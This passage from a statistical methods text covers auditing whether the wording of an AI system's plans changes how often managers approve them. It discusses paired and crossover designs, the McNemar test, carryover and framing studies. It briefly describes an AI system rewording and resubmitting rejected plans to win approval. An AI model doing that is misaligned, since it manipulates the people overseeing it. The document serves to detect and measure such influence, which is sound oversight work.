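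Calculating the bounds separately for each block narrows them, as it did for the deletion and addition plans in the first section. Approval rates for the low-risk plans were 90% and 84% under the two wordings, so their reversal rate must lie between 6% and 26%. For the high-risk plans, the approval rates were 42% and 24%, so the reversal rate must lie between 18% and 66%. Since the blocks are the same size, the overall reversal rate lies between 12% and 46%, which rules out the 80% that looked possible from the totals.

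An auditor can narrow the range further only by making an assumption, such as that the favourable text never turns an approval into a rejection. Then no plan falls in the "only in B" column, and the reversal rate is exactly 12%. This assumption seems reasonable for many plans, but this design can't test it, and there could be exceptions. A manager might distrust a plan when the text gives only its chance of success, but approve it when the text states the chance of failure.

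### Why 9 can seem larger than 221

Ratings from separate groups are hard to compare, although an auditor might prefer them to yes-or-no answers because a score from 1 to 10 carries more information. In 1999 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked people to rate how large a number was, from 1 for "very very small" to 10 for "very very large". One group gave the number 9 an average rating of 5.13 and another gave 221 an average of 3.10, though presumably nobody in either group believed that 9 is larger than 221.

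Birnbaum's explanation was that each number brings its own context to mind. People compare 9 with other single-digit numbers, where it is large, and 221 with other three-digit numbers, where it is small. If that is right, the two groups judged by different standards, so the order of their averages means little.

This particular result turns out to have another cause. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, suspected that people were confusing the numbers they rated with the numbers on the scale. Using the original scale, they replicated Birnbaum's result, with average ratings of 6.10 for 9 and 4.51 for 221. More than half of those who rated 9 answered "9". When people answered by moving a slider with no numbers on it, the order reversed, with averages of 2.61 for 9 and 3.79 for 221. It also reversed on a scale from 1 to 1,000.

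Birnbaum's warning still holds, because Leong and colleagues found other cases that the scale can't explain. On the slider, people rated 9 as larger than 009, although the two are equal. The leading zeros seem to make people compare 009 with three-digit numbers. A separate group rated −2 as larger than 2, probably because a negative number makes people think of other negative numbers.

Suppose one group of managers reads that the checkout update has a 95% chance of working and rates its risk at 4 out of 10, while another group reads that it has a 5% chance of failing and rates its risk at 6. The second group may think the update is more dangerous. Or both groups may think it is equally dangerous but use the scale differently. The word "failing" may have led the second group to compare the update with other updates that could fail, while the first group compared it with everything the company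 does.

Approvals are less exposed to this problem because the AI system carries out an approved plan no matter which manager approved it. If a wording changes what managers compare the plan with, and more of them approve it as a result, the wording has changed what the company does. An audit should therefore use approval as its main outcome and treat ratings as a possible clue to why approval differs between wordings. The context in which managers see the plan still has to be similar for each wording. If managers who read wording A see the checkout update after a run of reckless plans, and those who read wording B see it after a run of cautious ones, the auditor can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the earlier plans.

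### Calling the same drafter a tool or an employee

A recent experiment shows how this kind of design works with professionals, and how easily people can overstate its results. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gave managers in human resources and finance 20 minutes to review five job descriptions or budgets containing planted errors. Everyone in the same field received the same five drafts. One group read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool, another that "ALEX-3", an AI employee they supervised, had written them, and a third that a human employee called Alex had written them.

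The researchers randomly assigned each manager one label, which stayed the same for every document. They blocked the randomisation by field, by how often the managers reviewed other people's work and by whether they used AI tools daily. They rotated the order of the documents so that each appeared equally often in each position, which matters when people may run out of time. The analysis covered 813 managers: 261 with the tool label, 274 with the AI-employee label and 278 with the human label.

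The accuracy score, from 0 to 1, combined the share of planted errors that a manager caught with the share of her flags that were correct. Managers could also request another reviewer. Because the researchers expected most managers to do so when nothing was at stake, they also planned a version with stakes. In that version, managers who had missed most of the errors gained lottery-style tickets by making a request, and those who had caught most of them lost tickets. Without stakes, nearly all managers did request a reviewer. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, the AI system and others.

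On average, calling the AI system an employee instead of a tool had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts, the differences were much larger:

| | All managers, tool label | Change with AI-employee label | Managers with AI on the chart, tool label | Change with AI-employee label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
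| Accuracy score | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Requested a review, with stakes | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability given to self | 59 points | −1 point | 51 points | −9 points |
| Accountability given to the AI system | 14 points | +3 points | 19 points | +8 points |

Accuracy fell by 0.069, about 16% of the score under the tool label. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the word "employee" changes behaviour only where people take the idea of an AI employee seriously. Managers in those places may treat checking as someone else's job, which would explain why they caught fewer errors and asked for more help.

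The lack of a significant average effect doesn't show that the label makes no difference to most managers. The 95% interval for requests with stakes runs from about −6 to +11 points, so the effect could be large enough for a company to care about.

The subgroup is also small. In the initial survey, 23% of managers said their company had AI agents on its chart. If the share was similar in the experiment, the subgroup had about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. The accuracy and review results differed between the subgroup and the other managers at conventional levels of significance, but the shifts in accountability met only a looser standard.

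Wiles and colleagues randomly assigned the labels, but not which companies had AI agents on the chart. Companies that did were larger on average, and more of their respondents were in lower-level management. The researchers checked whether company size, the technology industry or daily use of AI could produce the same pattern, and none did. Some other difference between the companies could still be responsible.

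It is also unclear whether the researchers planned the subgroup comparison before they saw the data. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the outcomes, the blocks and a planned sample of about 790, but it doesn't mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan isn't public. With several outcomes and many ways to divide 813 managers, some subgroup will usually show a large difference by chance.

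The analysis also sometimes breaks the rule of counting everyone in the group they were assigned to. The researchers rightly kept managers who misremembered who had written the drafts, and treated the mistake as an outcome. But they excluded 44 people who failed an attention check after the review, and the accuracy scores cover only the 713 who submitted usable work. In the final sample, 88% of the tool group were in the United States, compared with 82% and 79% of the other two groups.

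The main weakness for a wording audit is that the texts differed in more than one word. In the version for finance managers, the AI tool was something the manager had "recently started using", while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, reported to the manager and appeared on the organisation chart. A manager might reasonably check the work of a familiar system less. The texts would fail the test of giving the decider the same facts, so the experiment measures the effect of a whole role rather than of wording alone.

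The draft with these figures dates from March 2026 and is marked preliminary. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, a later version came out in July 2026 with a new subtitle, "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight". The article reports the same 16% drop for the same subgroup and that the label had little effect on most managers.

BCG, whose research institute co-ran the study, doesn't mention the subgroup in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which states that managers found 18% fewer errors. A reader would take the figure to apply to managers in general, for whom the March draft reports almost no change. Krass's article for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, explains that the overall differences weren't significant. An auditor who finds a gap only on high-risk plans, or only among new managers,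 should state that condition wherever the figure appears.

### Fixed advice, varied presentation

Two other experiments from 2026 come closer to testing wording, because they kept an AI system's recommendation fixed and varied the text around it. Their results differ.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Participants then saw a portfolio recommended by an AI system and could revise their own. They were randomly assigned to see either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio and, separately, to see it with or without a short paragraph explaining the reasoning behind it. The explanation had no detectable effect.

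Including two portfolios made that result more informative, because an explanation could hardly have mattered if everyone had ignored the AI system. Participants did respond to its recommendations. 81% revised their choices, and about 37% of the difference between the two recommended portfolios carried over into their final choices. The added paragraph made no visible difference to how much they responded. An auditor can also vary the substance of some plans as well as the wording, which would reveal a manager whose verdicts are stable only because she approves everything. The pension result applies more narrowly, since the recommendations came from models of spring 2024 and an added explanation isn't a rewording.

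*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) found that changing the emphasis of the advice did have an effect. Its 240 participants ranked three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI system and ranked them again. Before the conversations, the researchers chose stocks that were about equally good investments and assigned the AI system a ranking to argue for. They separately randomised whether the AI system matched its manner to the participant's personality and whether it framed its arguments around the participant's circumstances and values. The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same.

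Matching the participant's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings. When the arguments fitted the participant's circumstances and values, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% otherwise. With 120 people in each group, the 95% interval for this 24-point difference is roughly 12 to 36 points. Fitting the arguments this way also doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI system's ranking.

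The tailored arguments did not detectably change how participants rated the AI system's correctness, trustworthiness or response quality, though participants reported feeling more influenced. An auditor who compared only managers' opinions of the AI system under two wordings could therefore miss a large change in what the managers decide.

The stock experiment probably shows the effect of emphasis under favourable conditions. The three stocks were about equally attractive, so a small influence could change their ranking, and the tailored arguments used details about the participant that a plain rewording wouldn't contain. A manager who reads that an update will probably destroy the customer database is likely to reject the update however the plan is worded. If most plans in an audit are that clear-cut, the average effect will be small even for a manager whose close decisions all depend on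 wording. The auditor can separate the two kinds of plan by blocking on how close they expect each decision to be, before any verdict comes in.

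## Showing the same decider both wordings

In the previous section's example, a manager approved 66% of plans in wording A and 54% in wording B, which was compatible with any reversal rate from 12% to 80%. An auditor can find the manager's rate by showing her each plan in both wordings and comparing her verdicts. But she may remember the plan and repeat her first verdict, which would make her look less affected by wording than she is.

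### The four-cell table

Suppose the manager judges 100 plans in both wordings. A random half of the plans appear first in wording A and the rest first in wording B, so that neither wording always has the advantage of going first. Several weeks of other work separate the two showings. Each plan then falls into one of four cells:

| | Approve in B | Reject in B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve in A | 48 | 18 | 66 |
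| Reject in A | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The approval rates are still 66% and 54%, but the auditor now knows that the verdict changed on 18 + 6 = 24 plans, a reversal rate of 24%. The auditor can also check whether, say, most of those 24 plans delete data.

The average wording effect is (18 − 6)/100 = 12 percentage points, as before, but the estimate is more precise. If b plans gain approval only in A, c plans gain it only in B, and there are n pairs, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

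(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

The paired interval runs from 2.7 to 21.3 points. When the manager judged a separate set of 100 plans in each wording, the same approval rates gave an interval from −1.5 to 25.5 points. She gives 200 verdicts either way. The paired interval is narrower because the auditor compares each plan with itself, so it no longer matters that some plans are much easier to approve than others.

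### The exact McNemar test

The auditor can use the exact McNemar test to check whether chance could easily produce a split as uneven as 18 to 6. The test uses only the pairs whose verdicts differ, because the 48 plans that the manager approved twice and the 28 that she rejected twice don't show which wording gets more approvals.

If neither wording had an advantage, each differing pair would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that 24 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 6, in either direction:

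p = 2 × [C(24,18) + C(24,19) + … + C(24,24)] / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.023

C(24,18) is the number of ways to choose 18 of the 24 pairs. A split this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

The test is exact because it counts the possible outcomes instead of using an approximation, which could mislead when few pairs differ. If only five pairs differ and all five favour A, the p-value is 0.0625. At least six pairs must differ for it to fall below the customary 0.05. A manager who rarely changes her verdict may therefore have to judge many plans before the test can detect an effect of wording.

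The McNemar test detects only an average wording effect, so it misses reversals that cancel out. If 12 of the 24 reversals had gone in each direction, the p-value would be 1. To judge whether a reversal rate of 24% is high, the auditor needs to know how often the decider would change her mind if she saw the same wording twice.

### Repeating some plans word for word

People sometimes give different verdicts on the same text because they are tired, have just dealt with an outage or find the plan a close call. The auditor can measure how often this happens by showing some plans twice in the same words. The excess is the reversal rate when the wording changes minus the reversal rate when it stays the same.

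Suppose the auditor picks another 50 plans at random, shows 25 twice in wording A and 25 twice in wording B, and leaves the same number of weeks between showings. The manager reverses herself on 5 of the 50, or 10%. Her reversal rate when the wording changed was 24%, so the excess is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 26.

The excess has an exact meaning if we treat each verdict as partly a matter of chance. Say the manager approves a certain plan with probability p when she reads wording A and probability q when she reads wording B, and that her second verdict doesn't depend on her first. Her verdicts then differ

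- with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) if she reads one wording each time;
- with probability 2p(1 − p) if she reads A twice;
- with probability 2q(1 − q) if she reads B twice.

The excess for this plan is the first probability minus the average of the other two:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

Across many plans, the excess is therefore the average squared change in the probability of approval. Apart from sampling error, it is zero only if the wording changes no plan's chance of approval. Rises and falls can't cancel because their squares are both positive, so the excess includes the balanced reversals that the McNemar test misses.

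Squaring also makes some large effects look small. If wording A raised every plan's chance of approval from 40% to 60%, the AI system would get 20 more approvals per 100 plans, but the excess would be only 4 points. The auditor should therefore report the average wording effect next to the excess.

The same formula shows why some plans must be repeated in wording A and others in wording B. Suppose the manager has a 50% chance of approving a plan each time she reads it in wording A, and always approves it in wording B. Her verdicts differ on half the plans when the wording changes, and also on half when she reads A twice. An auditor who repeated only wording A would therefore find no excess. But the manager never reverses herself on wording B, so the two same-wording rates average 25%, and the true excess is 25 points.

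A manager may recognise an identical text more easily than a reworded one and repeat her earlier verdict from memory. She would then change her verdict on identical texts less often than she otherwise would, making the effect of rewording look larger than it is.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, measured a baseline of this kind, though their deciders were language models. They asked three models for advice on 32 high-stakes choices, such as whether to have a medical treatment. Each question had a gain version, which gave the chance of a good outcome, and a loss version, which gave the chance of not getting one. Each model answered each version three times with yes, no or uncertain. Answers to the same version differed in 7.1% of comparisons, while answers to the gain and loss versions differed in 34.3%, about 27 percentage points more.

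The baseline also helped them judge the remedy of stating both probabilities in the question. With both stated, the gain and loss versions produced different answers only 6.7% of the time. That is about the rate repetition alone produces, so it need not reflect a remaining effect of wording.

Most of the changes were milder than a reversal. In a larger test with seven models, 98% of the changed answers moved into or out of "uncertain", and fewer than 1% of all pairs switched between yes and no. The same problem arises when a manager can approve, reject or ask for more information. An auditor who counts only switches between approval and rejection will miss a wording that makes the manager hesitate, but counting every change mixes hesitation with reversed decisions, so it is best to report both rates.

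Zhang and colleagues also had to allow for similarity among answers about the same scenario, so they computed their confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing whole scenarios at random, with all their answers, instead of single answers. An auditor with enough managers can draw managers at random in the same way, keeping each manager's answers together. The McNemar test would treat ten reversals by one erratic manager as ten independent pieces of evidence.

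In one respect the models were an easy case. Each question reached them separately, so they had no earlier answer to remember.

### Whether people notice and answer consistently

Many researchers avoid paired designs because they expect people to recognise the second version, guess the experiment's purpose and make their answers match. Researchers who use them often hide the connection with filler questions or a delay.

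Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018), in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*, tested masking in three experiments on attribute wording and choices between a sure option and a gamble. Both framing effects were measurable without filler or delay, and the researchers found no convincing evidence that masking was worthwhile. They think this fits the view that the two versions are really different questions. People who see them that way have no reason to make their answers match, much as McKenzie and colleagues would predict.

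Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, gave 89 students both versions of the disease problem in random order. Half the students saw the versions on one page and half on separate pages, which made no significant difference. Overall, 62% chose the sure programme when the text described lives saved and 34% when it described deaths, so at least 28% of the students switched programmes within a few minutes.

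The first answers alone show a much larger gap. Subtracting them from the totals gives the second answers:

| Chose the sure programme | Lives-saved text | Deaths text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answers | 34 of 45 (76%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| Second answers | 21 of 44 (48%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |
| All answers | 55 of 89 (62%) | 30 of 89 (34%) |

The gap falls from nearly 50 points on the first answers to 8 on the second. Lambdin and Shaffer concluded that the two designs lead to the same result, since in both a majority prefers the sure programme in one version and the gamble in the other. The designs do agree on the direction of the effect, but an auditor would estimate a much smaller effect from the second answers than from the first, even allowing for the small sample.

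The students also judged a pair of lotteries, one of which was better than the other in every respect. When the text listed the outcomes so that this was obvious, 96% chose the better lottery. When it merged some of the outcomes, which hid the advantage, 33% did. Among first answers alone, the figures were 96% and 39%, so including the second answers didn't narrow the gap.

A likely reason for the contrast is that people can make their answers match only if they see that the texts match. People can easily notice that saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, but it is much harder for them to notice that two lists of odds and prizes are the same. If so, they are more likely to make their answers match for a two-sentence plan with one number than for a long plan with many.

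In a second experiment, Lambdin and Shaffer asked 72 other students to guess what the researcher was trying to find out. They counted any answer that mentioned the effect of rewording as correct, but only 32% guessed correctly for the disease problem and 3% for the lotteries. A third problem asked which of two parents should be awarded custody of a child and then which should be denied it, and 7% guessed its purpose. But of 46 members of a society for research on judgement and decision making, 54% had expected the purpose of the custody problem to be completely transparent.

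These results are good evidence that people rarely work out the hypothesis. They are weaker evidence that people feel no pressure to be consistent, because a student can remember choosing the sure programme and choose it again without knowing what the researcher wants.

Reversals also appear in moral judgements. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argued that earlier experiments couldn't be used to estimate how common moral framing effects are, because they all showed each person only one version. They gave the same people both versions for four types of moral framing, and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgements are unreliable.

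### How much the effect shrinks

In 2021 the political scientists Clifford, Sheagley and Piston compared the designs on a larger scale. They ran six survey experiments in which some people answered a question once and others answered it twice, usually before and after reading something. The estimated effects didn't differ significantly between the designs, but the estimates from people who answered twice were much more precise. The three political scientists advised researchers to measure twice whenever possible. Only one of the experiments, with 900 students, gave the same person two wordings of a question.

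Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated the comparison with 13,163 American adults. Each person took part in six experiments, two of which, chosen at random, measured the answer only once. The researchers ran all six in three separate samples, which gave 18 comparisons. Measuring twice reduced the effect by an average of 20% (95% interval 11.5% to 28.5%) and roughly halved the standard error.

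Three of the experiments gave the same person both wordings. One asked about public spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". People were more supportive of assistance to the poor, but among those who answered both questions the gap was 20% to 33% smaller, depending on the sample. Across the three experiments, the reduction was 15% and not statistically significant, because in one sample a question about a drug-treatment clinic produced a much larger effect when people saw both wordings. Without that result, the reduction was 23%.

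These experiments are an imperfect guide to wording audits. The clinic was a quarter of a mile away in one version of a question and two miles away in the other, and another question changed the beneficiaries of affirmative action from racial minorities to women. People had good reason to answer the two versions differently, so they had less reason to make their answers match. Only the welfare question comes close to a rewording, and even its two versions may make people think of different programmes.

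Measuring each person twice can be worthwhile even if it reduces the measured effect by 20%, because it makes the estimate more precise. Jordan and colleagues simulated experiments with a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, assuming that measuring twice reduced the effect by 20% and halved the standard error. With about 400 people, they detected the effect 52% of the time when measuring once and 89% of the time when measuring twice. Measuring twice also lowered the average error of the estimates from 0.079 to 0.052. With about 1,600 people, the two designs were equally accurate, because random error was small enough that the 20% reduction offset the gain in precision. Most audits will have a sample size closer to 400.

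Putting more questions between the two measurements didn't help. If anything, each extra question reduced the effect by about 1%. But most people finished the survey in 5 to 10 minutes, so this result has little bearing on a gap of several weeks.

Jordan and colleagues also looked for signs that memory caused the reduction. In the three experiments that measured opinions before and after people read something, they asked people whether their view had changed. Among those whose answers had changed, 39% described the change correctly and half said their view was the same as before. Measuring twice reduced the effect by 54% among people who correctly described their change or lack of it, and by only 2% among everyone else. People who remember their first answer may feel bound by it. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because what people had read also affected how accurately they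 described their own answers, so the two groups aren't fully comparable.

If memory is the cause, the problem could be worse in an audit than in a survey. A respondent may soon forget an opinion about foreign aid, but a manager is likely to remember a plan to move the whole customer database, particularly if she had to defend her decision to colleagues.

### The case for each design

The main argument for showing each decider both wordings is that it requires fewer participants. Greenwald noted that when there are two treatments, giving both to everyone often requires fewer than half as many people as splitting them into groups. In simulations by the economist John List, splitting people into groups required up to four times as many participants to detect a small effect. The paired design also reveals individual effects. In *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (2025), List describes sending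 men and women to bargain with the same sports card dealers. In a sample of six dealers, the women's quotes were $10 higher on average, and three dealers had quoted the woman more. If he had used only each dealer's first quote, the difference would have been $1.67, and he could not have told which dealers were responsible.

But seeing one version can change how people judge the other. In one form of this effect, which Greenwald called sensitisation, people who see several treatments notice how they differ and respond to the difference. A manager who reads that a plan has a 95% chance of working, and then that it has a 5% chance of failing, may start to convert every percentage she sees between the two forms, which she wouldn't do in ordinary work.

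List illustrates the problem with an experiment by Uri Gneezy, in which a car salesman lies about the condition of a car and the lie costs the buyer either $250 or $1,000 in repairs. Of the people who read only the $250 version, 36% called the lie very unfair, compared with 18% of those who read both versions, presumably because it seemed mild next to the $1,000 lie. Birnbaum drew the opposite lesson from his experiment with 9 and 221, concluding that researchers who study subjective judgements should show each person both items.

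In 2012, Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn gave economists the arguments for and against paired designs, and later writers cite them for both. List credits them with the point that paired designs provide richer information, and praises their discussion of how one treatment can affect the response to the next. Jordan and colleagues cite them for the worry that people adjust their second answer to what they think the study is about.

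List himself names three assumptions that a paired design needs in addition to the usual ones. In a wording audit they would be:

- The auditor gets both verdicts on every plan. This fails if events overtake some plans before their second showing.
- The manager's standards stay the same between showings. A serious outage in the meantime could make her stricter about everything.
- The first showing has no influence on the second verdict.

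Waiting longer between showings makes the third assumption safer, because the manager forgets more, but it makes the other two riskier, because more can happen in the meantime. Randomising the order keeps an outage between showings from biasing the average wording effect, because the outage then affects the second showings of A and B alike. The outage can still change the reversal rate, which is another reason to schedule the same-wording repeats over the same weeks.

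List recommends a paired design whenever the experimenter can run it without people noticing, so that they treat both versions as ordinary events. Otherwise, he recommends great care before using one. His card dealers saw hundreds of customers a day and had no reason to connect two of them. Someone with a busy approval queue might likewise not connect two plans for an AI system to restart a test server. But a manager who sees a plan of some kind only once a year would notice a second version, so for the most consequential plans the auditor may have to show each decider only one wording.

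### Which design resembles real approval

Greenwald advised researchers to choose the design whose context resembles the setting they want to learn about. He thought persuasion experiments should often expose the same person to several sources, because newspaper readers and television viewers see competing messages side by side. But a manager who approves plans usually reads only one description of each. By Greenwald's rule, the single-wording design gives the better estimate of how many approvals an AI system gains from how it writes.

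A decider does see both wordings when an AI system rewords a rejected plan and resubmits it. An auditor can imitate this by resubmitting rejected plans in the other wording. Some plans must be resubmitted unchanged, because managers may approve a plan they narrowly rejected the first time, however it is worded. If 30% of reworded plans and 20% of unchanged ones are approved on resubmission, the new wording accounts for only 10 percentage points.

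For ordinary approvals, an auditor who wants the reversal rate needs two verdicts on the same plan, but can still run the single-wording experiment. Lambdin and Shaffer recommend showing both versions in random order, so that the first answers can serve as an experiment on their own. In the audit of 100 plans, the manager's first verdicts cover 50 plans in wording A and 50 in wording B, and she gave all of them before seeing any of those plans a second time. These verdicts give the fairest estimate of the average wording effect in ordinary work, but because they are only half the data, the 95% interval is about 19 points either side. The second verdicts complete the pairs needed for the reversal rate.

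## How the first wording affects the second verdict

When an auditor shows a manager the same plan in two wordings, the manager's second verdict may depend on the first wording as well as the second. Researchers call this influence carryover. It can hide most of a wording effect or exaggerate it, so the auditor needs to know which is more likely.

### How an earlier text can influence a later verdict

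Suppose the manager reads about the checkout update in one wording in March and in the other in April. She may remember her first verdict and repeat it without judging the plan again. Or she may judge it again and lean the other way, but keep to her first verdict because she doesn't want to contradict herself. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, call this wish for consistency an "opinion anchor". Telling her that she is free to change her mind may weaken the wish, but it won't make her forget her first verdict.

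The first text may also lead her to learn new facts. In March, the words "5% chance of failing" might worry her enough to phone an engineer, who tells her that the company can recover lost orders from its payment provider. She will still know this when she reads the second text in April, whatever its wording.

If a reviewer sees both wordings in one long session, she may be tired by the second and read it less closely. She may also recognize the plan, suspect the AI system of resubmitting it to get approval, and reject it out of distrust.

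Fatigue and distrust may lower a reviewer's approval by the same amount whichever wording she read first. Memory and the wish for consistency pull her second verdict towards her first. If the wording matters, first verdicts differ between the wordings, so the effect of this pull depends on which one she read first.

### The two-period crossover

In a two-period crossover, a random half of the plans appear in wording A and then B, and the other half in B and then A. Let a and b be the approval rates for wordings A and B on a first showing. On the second showing, approval changes by s regardless of which wording came first, and by a further cA if wording A came first or cB if wording B did.

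| | First showing | Second showing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A first, then B | a | b + s + cA |
| B first, then A | b | a + s + cB |

The auditor subtracts approval under B from approval under A at each showing:

- first showing: a − b, which is the true average wording effect;
- second showing: (a + s + cB) − (b + s + cA) = (a − b) − (cA − cB).

The crossover estimate is the average of the two:

estimate = (a − b) − (cA − cB)/2

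So the estimate equals the true effect minus half the difference in carryover. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves a general version of this result, in which both the effect and the carryover can vary between people. The estimate is right if the two carryovers are equal on average, even if neither is zero.

Showing the wordings in both orders, which researchers call counterbalancing, removes s from the estimate. Suppose wording A gets 60% approval on a first showing and wording B gets 50%, and distrust of repeated plans lowers approval by 8 points in both orders. At the second showing, A gets 52% and B gets 42%, so the gap is still 10 points. Counterbalancing doesn't correct the reversal rate, because the manager now rejects some plans she approved the first time, whatever their wording. The same-wording repeats show how many reversals come from this.

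Now suppose there is no distrust, but the manager repeats her first verdict from memory with probability 0.6 and otherwise judges the plan afresh. If she reads A first, she approves B 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 50% = 56% of the time. If she reads B first, she approves A 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 60% = 54% of the time.

| | First showing | Second showing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A first, then B | A: 60% | B: 56% |
| B first, then A | B: 50% | A: 54% |

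The approval gap between A and B is 10 points at the first showing and −2 at the second, which averages to 4. The formula gives the same answer. Reading A first raises later approval of B by 6 points, and reading B first lowers later approval of A by 6. The carryovers therefore differ by 12 points, and the estimate is too low by half of that, or 6 points. Counterbalancing doesn't help, because memory raises approval in one order and lowers it in the other.

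If the manager repeats her first verdict with probability m, the crossover estimate is (1 − m) times the true effect, and the gap at the second showing alone is (1 − 2m) times the true effect. When Lambdin and Shaffer's students answered the disease problem twice, the gap fell from nearly 50 points to 8. If memory alone were the cause, about 42% of them would have repeated their first answer. The average reduction of 20% that Jordan and colleagues found in their surveys corresponds to m = 0.2.

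If the manager remembers reworded plans as often as identical ones, memory lowers both reversal rates by the same proportion. With m at 0.6, a true reversal rate of 24% for reworded plans would appear as 9.6%, and a true rate of 10% for identical plans would appear as 4%. Both measured rates are far too low, but the first is still 2.4 times the second.

Carryover that follows only one of the wordings can make the estimated effect too large or too small. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* gives a medical example in which some patients take a drug and then a placebo. If the drug is still working during the placebo period, the placebo seems to help and the drug's advantage looks too small. The manager's phone call to the engineer would instead make the effect of wording look too large. If only wording B prompts such calls, and what she learns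 adds 8 points to her later approval of A, a true effect of 10 points appears as 14.

Greenwald raises a further problem with counterbalancing: the effect of a treatment may depend on how much practice the subject has had. Suppose the wording moves approval by 10 points when the manager is fresh and by 20 when she is tired and skims. A crossover within one session would give an average of 15, which is wrong for both states.

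### A study in which everyone had the same order

A recent experiment shows the drawback of auditing with only one order. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) mainly studies language models, but it also includes an experiment with 198 university students. Each student made four choices between a safe option and a gamble. The first two, about an outbreak and a threatened reserve fund, were described in terms of what would be saved, and the last two, about a storm and a wildfire, in terms of what would be lost. Before each choice, students could open up to four of seven cards with more facts about the options, such as cost, timing and reliability.

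| Cards opened | Chose safe option, gain scenarios | Chose safe option, loss scenarios | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | 77 of 112 (69%) | 105 of 213 (49%) | 19 points |
| 2 or 3 | 47 of 71 (66%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | −4 points |
| 4 | 142 of 213 (67%) | 81 of 133 (61%) | 6 points |

Chandramouli and Gernand say that the design can't show that wording sways people who read little and stops mattering once they read more. It therefore can't show that an organisation would protect its approvals by making managers open the details of every plan.

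Everyone read about the outbreak in terms of gains and the storm in terms of losses, so the 19-point gap may come partly from the topics. People may be less willing to gamble with lives than with equipment.

Position is another possible cause. The students' data cover only the row in which A comes first, where the gap is (a − b) − s − cA, and without the other order nothing cancels s. The students probably did change as they went along, because they opened at most one card in 28% of the gain decisions and 54% of the loss decisions. If tired students opened few cards and then clicked at random, they would choose the safe option about half the time, and they chose it in 49% of the late decisions in which they opened few cards. Fatigue could therefore produce much of the pattern without any effect of wording.

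The students also chose how many cards to open, so those who opened four may have been more careful to begin with. Most of the details the cards added counted against the gamble, so the cards weren't neutral. The statistical evidence that the gap differs with the number of cards opened is also weak. One analysis gave a p-value of 0.03 and another 0.06, and the intervals for students who opened two or more cards were so wide that they counted as "inconclusive" under the paper's decision rule.

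The experiment on language models avoided several of these problems. Chandramouli and Gernand gave the models a mirrored version of every scenario, so that each topic appeared as both a gain and a loss. They also started a new conversation for each choice so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. To test whether more information makes people less susceptible to wording, a researcher would have to give a random half of the students the mirrored versions, shuffle the order of the scenarios and randomly assign how many cards each student reads.

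### Why a test for carryover shouldn't choose the analysis

An auditor who has run a crossover in both orders might first test whether the carryovers differ. Each plan has appeared in both wordings by the end, so if the carryovers are equal, the A-first plans and the B-first plans should collect about the same number of approvals. The test compares these totals. If it showed no difference, the auditor would use all the verdicts, and otherwise only the first ones. Medical statisticians followed this two-stage procedure for years.

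The carryover test is too weak to rely on. In an audit of 100 plans with the memory problem described above, carryover would remove 60% of the wording effect, but the test would detect carryover only about one time in ten. Liu and Zhang found the same weakness in a survey in which 453 respondents rated spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". A comparison of first answers alone had an 80% chance of detecting a wording effect of 0.20 on the three-point scale. For the carryover test to have the same chance, the difference had to be 0.34. When the researchers lowered one group's second answers by 0.20 to simulate carryover, the test did not detect it. They point out that a study large enough for a reliable carryover test could usually have detected the wording effect from first answers alone.

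A test that does find carryover can mislead even more. In 1989 the statistician Peter Freeman showed that the two-stage procedure produces far too many false findings. Senn (2020) illustrates why in *Testing Times*, using 1,000 simulated trials of 24 patients each, in which the two treatments were equally good and nothing carried over. A sound test at the 5% level should find a treatment difference in about 50 of them. Comparing each patient's results under the two treatments gave 50 false findings, using only the first period gave 53, and the two-stage procedure gave 91. The carryover test was significant in 99 trials, and in 48 of those the first-period comparison then found a treatment difference that didn't exist.

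In a wording audit, chance may put the easier plans in the half shown with wording A first. Those plans would collect more approvals over the two showings, which can produce a false positive on the carryover test. The auditor would then use only the first verdicts, which compare wording A on easier plans with wording B on harder ones. Using all the verdicts would avoid this problem because it compares each plan with itself. Auditors who follow the test therefore tend to rely on the first verdicts when those verdicts are least trustworthy.

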